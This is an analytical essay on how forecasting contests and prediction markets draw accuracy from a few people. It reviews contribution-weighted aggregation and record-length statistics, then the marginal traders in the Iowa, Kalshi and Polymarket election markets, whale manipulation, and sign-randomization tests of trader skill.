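Relying on one person is riskier than averaging five. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in a Wall Street Journal panel in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, his forecasts of economic growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Finding five of the better forecasters is easier than finding the best one. Even if the ranking doesn't predict later accuracy, the average of five arbitrary people's forecasts is still much better than one arbitrary person's forecast.

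The best number of people to select varies. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional economists, the ten people with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the whole crowd. Accuracy fell as the researchers added more people. Five is a sensible default for an organiser who has a few dozen candidates and doesn't know how quickly skill declines down the ranking.

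### Weighting people by their contribution

A person's own accuracy is not the only possible basis for selection. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, use the leave-out contribution instead. Their contribution-weighted model has four steps:

1. Score the crowd's average forecast on each resolved question, with and without a given person.
2. Average the differences over all the questions that the person answered.
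3. Drop everyone whose average is zero or below.
4. On new questions, weight the remaining people in proportion to their averages.

They score forecasts from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect and a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question earns 75. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80, 60 and 40 percent, and it happens. Their average of 60 percent scores 84. Without the first person, the average would be 50 percent, which scores 75, so that person contributed +9. Without the third, it would be 70 percent, which scores 91, so that person contributed −7. The second person contributed zero. If their average contributions over many questions looked like this, the model would use only the first person's forecasts.

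Budescu and Chen tested the model on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 current events. They kept the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions.

| How the forecasts were combined | People included | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution | 220 | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 86.5 |
| Equal weights | 420 | 83.7 |
| Weighted by past score, best scorers only | 220 | 80.1 |
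| Weighted by past score | 420 | 77.4 |

Weighting by contribution brought the crowd 28 percent closer to a perfect score than equal weights did. About 60 percent of this improvement came from dropping people, and the rest from the weights.

Weighting forecasters by their past scores did worse than weighting them equally, which seems to contradict the case for selecting people by their record. Budescu and Chen think this happened because forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so raw scores barely distinguish them. The contribution measure rewards people who are right when most of the crowd is wrong. Raw scores also depend on which questions people answer, and volunteers on this site chose their own. Fantasy football rankings avoid that problem because they compare managers who played in the same seasons.

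In this first test, the weights for each question came from all the other questions, including later ones, which a real organiser could not use. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a stricter test on 90 new questions, updating the weights each time a question was resolved. The model brought the crowd 39 percent closer to a perfect score and did better than the simple average on 71 of the 90 questions, but it did 10 percent worse on economic questions.

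Their second data set was a European Central Bank survey in which professional forecasters gave probabilities for ranges of inflation and economic growth. For inflation, the model's score was 7 percent closer to perfect than the simple average's. A simple average of forecasts from the six people with the highest contributions was 11 percent closer, but groups of one or two did worse than the whole panel. Budescu and Chen arrived at six by comparing group sizes on the same data, so an organiser who has to choose the size in advance should expect a smaller gain.

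For economic growth, both the full panel and the model did worse than someone who gave every range the same probability, so there was no expertise to select for. Skill was also specific to the subject, as 41 percent of the forecasters contributed positively for one indicator but not the other. But on the volunteer website, people who contributed positively on military questions also tended to do so on policy and politics.

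One response is to choose different people for each question. Nebbione, Doran and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to do this on first-year data from the Good Judgment Project (*Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting*). They report better Brier scores than with standard weighting. A programming error let some test questions into the training data, though they say it did not affect this comparison.

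### How many resolved questions selection needs

People at the top of a ranking are usually both skilled and lucky, and the luck does not carry over. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2 percent in one season average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. In the Good Judgment Project's polls, the correlation between one season's scores and the next was 0.38, so the same people should average 0.38 × 2.4 = 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in the next season. In the markets, where the correlation was 0.20, they should average only 0.5 standard deviations above it.

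These are averages for the selected group, and individuals vary widely around them. With a correlation of 0.38, about one in six of the selected people would score below the overall mean in the next season, and with a correlation of 0.20, nearly one in three would.

Luck affects a longer record less. If r is the original correlation, a record h times as long has a reliability of hr/(1 + (h − 1)r), according to the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool from psychological testing. The table shows the results for the polls, assuming, for illustration, 100 questions per season and constant individual skill. The lead is how far above the mean the top 2 percent would be in the following season, in standard deviations.

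| Resolved questions in the record | Correlation with next season's score | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.62 | 1.5 |

Even with an unlimited record, the lead would be only 1.5, because luck will also affect next season's scores. On the same assumptions, a season of market earnings is about as reliable as a poll record of 40 questions.

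*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 511 registered participants gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss in each football match. Before every match, the researchers averaged the forecasts of the people with the best scores so far, so they were choosing people on a short record. A higher total score is better, and someone who gave all three results the same probability would have scored 4,267.

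| Forecasts combined | Total score over 64 matches |
|---|---|
| Current leader only | 4,438 |
| Top 5 | 4,525 |
| Top 10 | 4,549 |
| Top 20 | 4,553 |
| Everyone | 4,567 |
| Weighted by contribution | 4,601 |

Every select group did worse than the simple average of everyone's forecasts, and the smallest did worst. Early in the tournament, the ranking depended on only a few matches, so most of the leaders had been lucky.

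Inácio and colleagues tested how much even the final ranking could show by simulating 100,000 tournaments, treating the winner's forecasts as the true probabilities. This made the winner the best forecaster in every simulation, but he or she finished first in only 28 percent of them. Pure luck would give each of the 57 contestants about a 2 percent chance of finishing first, so 64 matches contain some information about skill, but they are far too few to identify the best forecaster. They are also too few to show which method of combining forecasts is best, so the contribution-weighted model's lead over the simple average, about half a point per match, could easily be luck.

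Budescu and Chen's minimum of ten questions is therefore low. They illustrate the role of luck with a sports league in which home teams win 60 percent of games. Over ten games, there is a 37 percent chance that home teams win no more than half, so someone who correctly favours them can easily look no better than someone guessing at random.

More elaborate weights need even longer records, because the organiser must estimate how strongly people's errors correlate as well as how accurate they are. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the best weight for the first of two unbiased forecasters as

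(1 − ρq)/(1 + q² − 2ρq)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors and q is the first person's typical error divided by the second's. If ρ is 0.9 and the two are equally accurate, each should get half the weight. If the first person's typical error appears to be 10 percent smaller, the formula gives that person all the weight. If it appears to be 10 percent larger, the weight falls to 4 percent. A short record could easily produce either mistake.

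Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a record is long enough to justify using weights instead of a simple average. The test assumes that the simple average is at least as good as the proposed weights, and finds the version of that assumption that best fits the record. The organiser uses the weights only if the record would be very unlikely even under that version. In their simulations with short records, the test made fewer mistakes than cross-validation, the usual method, which tests weights on questions left out when calculating them.

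Atanasov and colleagues note that finding the superforecasters took thousands of participants, hundreds of questions and several years. They suggest that smaller projects may need to select more than the top 2 percent of participants.

### Selecting people before any question resolves

An organiser who has no results can compare people's answers with each other. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues show mathematically and in simulations that, on yes-or-no decisions, people who agree more often with others tend to be more accurate. Suppose most people are right 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time agrees with a random other person on 56 percent of questions, and someone who is right 55 percent of the time on 51 percent. In a large crowd the majority would nearly always be right, so agreement with it would be almost as informative as the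 outcomes.

In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) ranked probability forecasters in 14 data sets without using known outcomes. They used five peer prediction methods, which reward honest answers that nobody can check by comparing each person's answers with other people's. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10 percent of forecasters or the top ten people, whichever was more. This was consistently more accurate than the simple average and three other methods that also work without known outcomes. The choice among the five rankings made no significant difference. Accuracy peaked with roughly the top 5 to 20 percent.

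These methods depend on the crowd being right often enough to serve as a guide. If most people make the same mistake, judging forecasters by their agreement with the crowd can reward those who share it. The contribution-weighted model instead favours people who depart from the crowd and turn out to be right, but it can only identify them once questions have resolved.

Written explanations are another source of evidence. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 55,463 explanations that Good Judgment Project participants gave for their forecasts. The scores covered 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics on past cases or oversimplifying a complex situation. The researchers then combined each explanation's scores into one, with weights fitted to the forecasters' accuracy.

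Across forecasters, this score had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy, compared with 0.39 for older methods of text analysis. The 0.51 is higher than the 0.38 correlation in accuracy between seasons, but it relates explanations to accuracy in the same season. When the researchers used one season to predict the next, past accuracy was a better guide than explanations to which people would do well. The explanations were better at predicting which individual forecasts would be accurate.

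Human ratings of the explanations correlated at 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the language models' ratings. The human raters favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relationship with a forecast's accuracy. The language models' ratings also correlated at 0.46 with accuracy on a separate set of forecasts collected after the models' training data ended, so their success was probably not just due to outcomes that appeared in that data.

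The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than at distinguishing the very best, so they are more useful for removing people from a crowd than for choosing the best five. They could be particularly valuable for assessing newcomers, who have no record yet.

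## Election markets: the Iowa exchange from 1988 and Kalshi in 2024

Researchers who study forecasting contests decide whose predictions count, but in a market each trader's influence on the price depends on the size and timing of their trades. A small group of traders could therefore set the price without anyone having chosen them. Economists have looked for such a group in election markets since 1988, when the University of Iowa opened one for the presidential race between George Bush and Michael Dukakis.

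### Biased traders and an accurate price

*Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) describes the Iowa market, which was open only to members of the university. Its 192 traders invested an average of about $25 each. A share in a candidate paid $2.50 times the candidate's share of the popular vote, so prices predicted vote shares rather than the probability of winning. A price of $1.33 for a Bush share implied that he would get 53.2 percent of the vote.

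On the eve of the election, prices implied that Bush would lead Dukakis by 8.1 percent of their combined vote, and he won by 7.9 percent. The final polls of six major organisations put his lead between 4.2 and 11.6 percent, and the closest was off by 1.2 points. Traders don't seem to have simply copied the polls, since new poll results had no detectable effect on prices, apart from one in August that came out on the day students returned to campus and trading resumed.

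The traders favored their own candidates in both their opinions and their trades. After the third debate, 80 percent of Dukakis supporters thought Dukakis had done better than Bush, but only 22 percent of Bush supporters agreed. On an average day, 62 percent of the Bush supporters who traded bought more Bush shares than they sold, compared with 31 percent of the Dukakis supporters.

Forsythe and colleagues considered three explanations for how these traders produced such an accurate price. They rejected luck because six of the next seven election markets they ran also worked well. They also rejected the idea that the two camps' biases had cancelled out. By election day, Bush supporters were only 47 percent of the traders and held half of the money, which the researchers considered too little support for Bush to produce the right forecast.

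The second rejection is not convincing, because it assumes that the price would mirror the traders' own preferences. Suppose that Bush supporters expected Bush to get 57 percent of the vote and Dukakis supporters expected Bush to get 49 percent. If the two camps had equal money, the price would settle at around 53 percent, very close to the result. An even split of the money is therefore consistent with the two camps' biases cancelling out, as long as their errors are equal and opposite.

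### The 22 marginal traders

Forsythe and colleagues preferred the marginal trader hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a market's price depends on a few active, unbiased traders whose offers are closest to the current price, so the average trader's bias matters little.

Suppose a marginal trader thinks Bush shares are worth $1.33 and offers to sell them at $1.35 and buy them at $1.31. Bush supporters who want more shares buy at $1.35, and the price cannot rise further until the marginal trader runs out of shares. Dukakis supporters who want to get rid of Bush shares sell at $1.31, and the price cannot fall further until the marginal trader runs out of cash. The implied vote share stays between 52.4 and 54 percent, and the marginal trader earns four cents on each share bought from a Dukakis supporter and sold to a Bush supporter.

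To find these people, the researchers used the difference between posting an offer and accepting someone else's. A trader counted as marginal if, on at least three days in the last three weeks of the campaign, either of two things happened:

- another trader accepted one of their offers
- they had an offer within two cents of the last price at the end of the day

Only 22 of the 192 traders qualified. The last two rows of the table show bias, measured as how many more shares per day, net of sales, a candidate's own supporters bought than the rival's supporters did.

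| | Marginal traders | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 22 | 170 |
| Average investment | $56 | $21 |
| Median rate of return | 9.6% | 0% |
| Bias in trading Bush shares | 0.6 (not significant) | 2.7 |
| Bias in trading Dukakis shares | 2.5 (not significant) | 3.0 |

Forsythe and colleagues conclude that the marginal traders showed no bias, which is reasonable for Bush shares. For Dukakis shares, the marginal traders' measured bias was almost as large as that of the other 170 people, but their purchases varied so much from day to day that the bias was not statistically significant. The data therefore do not rule out a substantial bias in their Dukakis trades.

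The higher returns are also weak evidence of insight into the election. A trader can make money by buying at $1.31 and selling at $1.35 while knowing nothing about the campaign except the current price.

The researchers also argue that marginal traders could recognize real news. On 52 of the 64 days without a large price change, these traders did not buy as the price rose or sell as it fell. On three of the four days with a large change, they traded in the same direction as the price. But other people accept a standing offer to sell when they are pushing the price up, so much of the marginal traders' behaviour on quiet days may simply result from posting offers.

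Every trade in this market required someone to have posted an offer, so some traders would probably have met the definition even if the price had been badly wrong. The study shows that a small group posted the offers closest to the price, but not what the price would have been without them.

### Tests outside the Iowa market

One way to test the hypothesis is to see whether a crowd without marginal traders can be just as accurate. In *The wisdom of the few or the wisdom of the many?*, Blackwell and Pickford (2011) asked students to predict the class average on an exam, with no market where anyone could correct others' mistakes by trading against them. The students' predictions were about as accurate as the Iowa markets. Students with better grades did not predict better, and those who did well on one task did no better than others on the next.

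This shows that a crowd can be that accurate without marginal traders, so the Iowa market's accuracy alone is not evidence for them. It does not show that the Iowa price worked like an average. The students were predicting a result they would produce themselves, and each knew something about their own preparation, so their information was probably much more varied than that of 192 people following the same presidential campaign. The lack of consistently good predictors is also weak evidence against skill, because skill rarely shows in a few predictions per person.

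Another test is to put informed traders into a market and see whether they correct the price. McManus and Blackwell (2010) did this in *An Exploration of Market Efficiency and the Marginal Trader Hypothesis*, using three laboratory sessions with six or twelve participants each. The asset had three possible values, and the researchers gave some participants inside information about the true one. Prices mostly stayed near the middle value and did not move reliably to the true one. The experiment was small and its rounds were short, but it suggests that a few informed traders are not always enough to correct the price.

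Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, provide better evidence that a minority improves prices. They ran markets on world events for a year and a half and paid out about £70,000 to participants. An automated market maker changed the price after every trade, so the price at which someone stopped trading was a clue to what they believed. The researchers then checked what the same person did on returning to the market, using the regression

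Δp = α + β(p₀ − p₁) + error

Here p₁ is the price at which the person last stopped trading, p₀ is the price they find on returning, and Δp is how far their new trade moves the price. A negative β means the person pushes the price back toward their earlier estimate. Bossaerts and colleagues called people with a significantly negative β "price-sensitive", since an informed trader should buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high.

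The classification does not use the outcomes of the events, so it did not guarantee that price-sensitive traders would improve prices. Their trades did make prices better at separating events that happened from events that did not. Everyone else's trades, taken together, made prices worse at this, and their largest trades had the worst effect. Bossaerts and colleagues found the same pattern in four earlier sets of markets, in which researchers had bet on whether scientific experiments would replicate.

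However, the helpful minority differed from market to market. The person who was price-sensitive in the most markets met that test in 64 and failed it in 42 others. Some of those failures may reflect too few trades for a clear statistical result, but the questions ranged from epidemics to economics, and few people know about all of them. In the replication markets, the method worked better when the researchers treated anyone who was price-sensitive in one market as informed in all of them, presumably because those markets all drew on the same expertise. A platform with varied questions may therefore need a broad membership to have the right people for each question, even if each price depends on only a few of them.

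### Kalshi's traders in 2024

The Iowa market was tiny, and later Iowa markets limited each person's investment to $500. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied a much larger market using anonymized records from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. Kalshi's election markets opened a month before the 2024 presidential election, and traders spent $338 million on contracts there.

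Kalshi's traders were unrepresentative of voters, as 86 percent were male and half were under 30. Most of the money came from strongly Democratic areas. Weighted by trading volume, the average trader's home area had voted only 28 percent Republican. Critics of prediction markets had argued that such a young, male crowd would overrate Donald Trump, but if people had simply bet on their local favourite, the market should have favoured Kamala Harris.

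In the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign, Kalshi's price gave Trump a 57 percent chance on average, while three leading poll-based models gave him 50 or 51 percent. Because Trump won, Kalshi had a better Brier score, 0.185 against 0.241 to 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. This is only one event, and the models would have scored better than Kalshi if Harris had won. In 24 House races, where people traded only $236,000 in total, Kalshi did worse than the polling site FiveThirtyEight, scoring 0.241 against 0.192.

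Crane and Strumpf divided the traders by how often they traded. In the table, a bet on Trump means buying a contract that pays if he wins or one that pays if Harris does not win.

| Trades per person | Share of users | Share of all trading volume | Share of money spent buying the two main presidential contracts | Part of that money bet on Trump | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 2% | 27% | −55.9% |
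| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 20% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 23% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 20% | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 35% | 64% | +1.5% |

People who made a single trade put 73 percent of their money on Harris and had by far the lowest returns. Crane and Strumpf compare such a trade to a vote cast with money, though they acknowledge that some of these people may just have wanted the bigger payout on the less likely candidate.

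The returns are weak evidence of forecasting skill because they depend so much on who won. The single-trade group paid an average of 44 cents for contracts that pay $1, and 27.5 percent of its bets won. If Harris had won, 72.5 percent of them would have won, and buying one contract in each bet would have earned a gain of about 65 percent. The heaviest traders had bets on both sides, so they would have nearly broken even whoever won.

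The direction of people's trades is more informative. Crane and Strumpf did not know how individuals voted, so they used the vote in each trader's home zip code. Someone from an area that voted 80 percent for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Among people with one to ten trades, those counted as Republicans put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates than those counted as Democrats did. The gap was 4.5 points among people with 11 to 100 trades and zero among those with more than 100.

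These gaps look small because most zip codes contain many supporters of both parties. In areas where more than 75 percent had voted the same way, the gap was 31 points for people with one trade and 37 points for those with two to ten. People with more than 100 trades still showed no significant gap.

About four-fifths of heavy traders' volume came from people who held substantial positions on both sides, and those people showed no partisan gap. Heavy traders who stuck to one side still had a gap of 4.8 points, or 20 points in strongly partisan areas. Many heavy traders seem to be unaffected by their politics because they trade on price movements instead of betting on a winner.

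The heavy traders who bet on both sides did not forecast better than the market either. The prices they paid implied that 51.4 percent of their bets would win, and 50.7 percent did. Crane and Strumpf call their study the first direct confirmation of the marginal trader hypothesis in a major election market. The study gives much stronger evidence that the most active traders were unbiased than that they were well informed. Testing whether they were well informed requires results from many separate events, such as those in Polymarket's account records.

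It is also unclear how much heavy traders controlled the price. People with more than 100 trades generated 93 percent of all volume but supplied only about 55 percent of the money spent buying the two main presidential contracts, probably in part because they bought and sold the same contracts repeatedly. Less active traders supplied the other 45 percent, which is enough to affect a price.

Trading on other exchanges may have set Kalshi's price. It moved closely with prices on Polymarket and Betfair, and Crane and Strumpf say that records from one exchange cannot show which market led. A trader who buys on Kalshi whenever its price falls below Polymarket's keeps the two prices close without needing any view about the election.

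PredictIt limits each person to $850 per contract. Crane and Strumpf argue that this stops profit-seeking traders from outweighing partisan ones. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58 percent of their bets on Trump, and registered Democrats 36 percent. In 2024, its Brier score of 0.219 was worse than those of the four markets without such a limit. However, that ranking again depends on Trump's victory, and PredictIt differs from the other markets in its fees and users. The 22-point gap in 2016 is also not clearly larger than Kalshi's, because it is based on traders' own party registration and Kalshi's is based on their neighbours' votes.

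### When the few are rich instead of skilled

Without limits on stakes, the people who move the price may be those with the most money. In 2012, one trader on the exchange Intrade bet heavily on Mitt Romney, who lost the election. Such a trader might be sincerely mistaken or trying to influence the campaign. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that the more the public trusts market forecasts, the more wealthy partisans gain by manipulating them. A higher price could help a candidate keep donors, raise supporters' morale or increase turnout. According to Crane and Strumpf, Rothschild and Sethi found that Intrade's prices leaned toward the views of the best-funded traders more than those of the best-informed.

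In 2024, a French trader using several Polymarket accounts bet more than $30 million on Trump. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at $45 million. Sethi at first suspected manipulation but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, when the trader's identity and motive became known.

In the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5 percent, which was 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's and one to two points higher than Betfair's and the bookmakers'. The gap is a rough estimate of how much the French trader may have moved the price. It could be too low if traders elsewhere followed Polymarket, or too high because Polymarket had different users. Polymarket had the best score of the eight forecasters that Crane and Strumpf compared because Trump won, but its higher price would have given it the worst score if he had lost,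 so a single election cannot show whether a very large trader improved the forecast.

Smart and colleagues used a simulation, in which the true value is known, to study how much money it takes to distort a price. They created 100 well-informed traders and added one "whale", a trader with far more money than anyone else, who always believed the contract was worth about 10 cents more than its true value. In a simplified version of their model, the price settles where buying and selling balance:

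(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0

Here ρ is the whale's share of all the money in the market, η is the true value, W is the whale's estimate, and m is the price. Rearranging this gives

m − η = ρ(W − η)

The error in the price is therefore the whale's share of the money times the whale's own error. A whale who has 40 percent of the money and whose estimate is 10 points too high raises the price by 4 points. In the full simulations by Smart and colleagues, a whale needed about 40 percent of the money to cause an error they considered meaningful.

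That threshold assumes the whale is wrong by only 10 points. A manipulator willing to buy at almost any price behaves like someone who thinks the contract is worth a full dollar, and by the same formula could move a price from 50 to 55 cents with only 10 percent of the money. The distortion would fade as the manipulator's money ran out, and better-informed traders could profit by betting against it. In the simulations, prices recovered more slowly when the other traders based their estimates entirely on the market price, but moderate reliance on it made little difference.

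The formula also suggests a limit on how much the marginal traders in Iowa could have done. The 22 of them had invested only about a quarter of the money in the market, so if everyone else had overestimated Bush's vote share by 4 points, the price would still have been about 3 points too high. They could keep the price accurate with so little money only if the other traders' biases mostly pointed in opposite directions, letting them keep buying shares from one camp and selling to the other.

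## Polymarket, 2023 to 2025: the 3 percent of accounts classed as skilled

Polymarket allows a better test than a single presidential election of whether a market's most active traders are well informed. It has settled bets on tens of thousands of events, and a public blockchain records every trade under the account that made it. *Prediction Market Accuracy* analyses these records. It is an April 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, finance researchers at London Business School and Yale. According to The Jerusalem Post, the paper's data cover 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025.

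The researchers conclude that about 3 percent of Polymarket accounts make its prices accurate, and that neither the wisdom of the crowd nor insider trading explains the accuracy. They have good evidence that a minority of accounts pushes prices in the right direction. It is less clear which accounts belong to that minority, or whether prices would stay accurate without the other accounts.

### How accurate the prices are

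Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) studied about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. The questions covered twelve subject areas, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. Events given a probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time, according to the summary from the journal PNAS quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The researchers also found systematic over- and underestimation in some important areas. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) likewise found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject and the time left before the outcome.

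An earlier version of the PNAS study, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. Calibration alone cannot support this claim, because forecasts can be calibrated without distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) imagines a market for a sports league without draws that gives one team in each game a 100 percent chance of winning and is wrong 1 percent of the time. Its calibration is slightly worse than that of a market that always gives each team a 50 percent chance, but its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 instead of 0.25.

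Companies that run markets have a reason to prefer the easier standard. When researchers used Brier scores and a similar measure to criticise political markets in the 2024 election, a Kalshi spokesman replied that calibration was the right measure of accuracy, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*

One day before earnings announcements, Polymarket was right 78 percent of the time about whether companies would beat expectations, compared with 62 percent for Wall Street analysts. This comparison comes from Gómez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, and from a separate paper by the same four researchers. In Decker's comparisons, prediction markets consistently beat every other forecast except the odds in sports betting markets.

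A small group of proven forecasters may still do as well as Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket in 16 races, on the day before the election. The scores count Alaska, which was still undecided, as a Democratic win. About 80 percent of the difference comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, all states where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did and the Democrat won. The 16 races are therefore closer to one test of optimism about Democrats than to 16 separate ones. Good Judgment also sells the superforecasters' forecasts and ran the comparison itself.

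### Flipping the direction of trades

Profits are a poor guide to which Polymarket traders are well informed. Brown (2026), in *Polymarket Losers Are Discovering an Age-Old Truth*, accepts that the top 1 percent of accounts take about three-quarters of the gains but considers the figure meaningless, because profits are generally this concentrated in betting markets. In daily fantasy sports in 2015, 1.3 percent of players took 91 percent of the profits.

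InGame reports that the top 2 percent of Polymarket traders held contracts that paid 8 to 15 cents more on average than they had cost, and infers that these traders were not just lucky. That difference doesn't establish skill, because a ranking by profit would put people whose contracts paid off at the top even if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore compare each account with random versions of itself. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes the procedure, called sign randomization:

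1. Take all of an account's trades and add up the profit or loss.
2. Keep the events, contracts, amounts, prices and times of the trades, but toss a virtual coin for each event. On heads, turn every purchase in that event into a sale and every sale into a purchase.
3. Add up the profit that this imaginary account would have made.
4. Repeat the tosses 10,000 times and count how often the imaginary profit is at least as high as the real one.

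Flipping a trade turns a profit into an equal loss. If the event happens, someone who bought at 40 cents gains 60 cents, and someone who sold at 40 cents loses 60. The researchers use one coin toss per event because a bet on Trump to win and a bet on Harris to lose amount to the same bet.

Suppose a trader gained $40, $30 and $20 in three events and lost $10 in a fourth, for a total profit of $80. Only two of the 16 possible combinations of gains and losses give $80 or more, so a trader who chose directions at random would have a 12.5 percent chance of making at least that much. The researchers require less than 5 percent, so this trader would count as lucky.

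| Class | Result compared with random directions | Share of accounts | Share of all gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Better than at least 95% of random versions | 3.14% (54,477 accounts) | Over 30%, including market makers |
| Market makers | Identified separately, by how they supply offers | 0.1% | Included above |
| Lucky winners | A profit that could be chance | 29.0% | 69% |
| Unlucky losers | A loss that could be chance | 61.4% | None |
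| Unskilled losers | Worse than at least 95% of random versions | 6.4% (110,703 accounts) | None |

Most of the gains went to people the test could not distinguish from lucky bettors. The skilled accounts and market makers earned about four times as much per account as the lucky winners, but there were nine times as many lucky winners. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12 percent of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled. A list of Polymarket's biggest winners is therefore a poor way to find its best forecasters.

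### Evidence that the skill is real

The researchers divided the events at random into two sets and ran the test on each. Of the accounts that counted as skilled in the first set, 44 percent passed again in the second. Someone who chose the direction of each trade by tossing a coin would pass no more than 5 percent of the time. Nechepurenko compares the 44 percent with roughly 10 percent in published studies of mutual-fund managers, but the comparison is loose because funds differ from Polymarket accounts in many ways.

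The second kind of evidence is the timing of trades. When skilled accounts bought more of a contract than they sold, its price tended to rise in the next period and the event was more likely to happen. Gómez-Cram writes that these accounts react to news as soon as it arrives and make prices more accurate throughout a market's life. The majority of accounts produce most of the trading volume, but their trades do not improve accuracy.

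The link between skilled accounts' purchases and final outcomes is convincing only for events that weren't used to choose the accounts. An account counts as skilled because its contracts paid off, so its purchases are bound to have predicted the outcomes of the events used to classify it. Bossaerts and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying traders without using outcomes.

The researchers also identify ways skilled traders could make money without inside information. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026), which summarises the paper's June revision, lists faster or better analysis of public data, bets against the crowd's habitual mistakes, and trades that correct inconsistent prices between related contracts. For example, if one of two candidates must win and their contracts cost 55 and 48 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.03 and pay out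 only $1. This pushes the combined price back toward $1 and requires no opinion about the election.

Decker provides indirect support with a different method. People who win a bet tend to spend much of the money on the kinds of contract they already trade. A win at fair odds is largely luck, so the extra money enters those markets for reasons unrelated to how predictable they are. Decker found that this money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run, as one would expect if other traders quickly correct prices moved by uninformed trading. Decker notes that the prospect of more money might still persuade people to build better forecasts in the long run.

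### Skilled people it misses, and unskilled people it may include

The test rarely detects skill in people who trade only occasionally. With bets of equal size, even a trader who is always right needs at least five events to pass, because someone guessing coin tosses would get four in a row right 6 percent of the time. The next table shows the chance of passing for a trader who makes equal bets at even odds and is right 60 percent of the time. That would be an excellent record, returning an average of 20 percent per bet.

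| Events traded | Correct bets needed to pass | Chance that this trader passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% |
| 30 | 20 | 29% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% |
| 400 | 217 | 99% |

According to Nechepurenko, the main analysis covered only accounts that had traded in at least ten events. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, gives the minimum as ten trades. Yet the 3.14 percent seems to be a share of all accounts, because 54,477 is 3.14 percent of about 1.73 million. Many of those accounts may have placed only a bet or two. The skilled share of accounts with enough trading to be tested must be higher, and the other 97 percent of all accounts must include some capable forecasters with short records.

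The test can also mistake a habit of buying likely outcomes for skill. Suppose someone buys one contract in each of ten events for 95 cents, and 95 percent is the right probability every time. This person knows nothing the market doesn't and has an expected profit of zero. But there is about a 60 percent chance that all ten contracts pay off. Only one in 1,024 combinations of coin tosses would match that profit, so the account would count as skilled.

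Longer records reduce this error but don't remove it. An uninformed buyer of 95-cent contracts would pass the skill test 36 percent of the time with 20 bets and 12 percent of the time with 100, instead of the intended 5 percent. People who bet on long shots could be misclassified the other way, as "unskilled losers", after a normal run of losses.

The error arises because the random versions contain as many sales at 95 cents as purchases, and selling an almost certain contract nearly always loses money. A fairer comparison would keep the direction of each trade and redraw the outcomes, using the price paid as the probability. Ten wins at 95 cents would then be an ordinary result.

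Another study shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Macey and Enriques report that Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir picked out 210,718 cases in which an account's trading in one market looked unusual. In the cases that had resolved, the account had backed the winning side 75.03 percent of the time. That rate is high, but it is only 0.68 percentage points above the 74.35 percent implied by the prices paid.

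A preference for favourites would carry over to new events, so it could account for part of the 44 percent persistence. A single lucky opinion could also account for part of it. Someone who backed Republicans in dozens of races in November 2024 could be right in both random sets of events because of one national swing. Choosing accounts on earlier events and testing them on later ones would guard against this kind of luck better than a random split.

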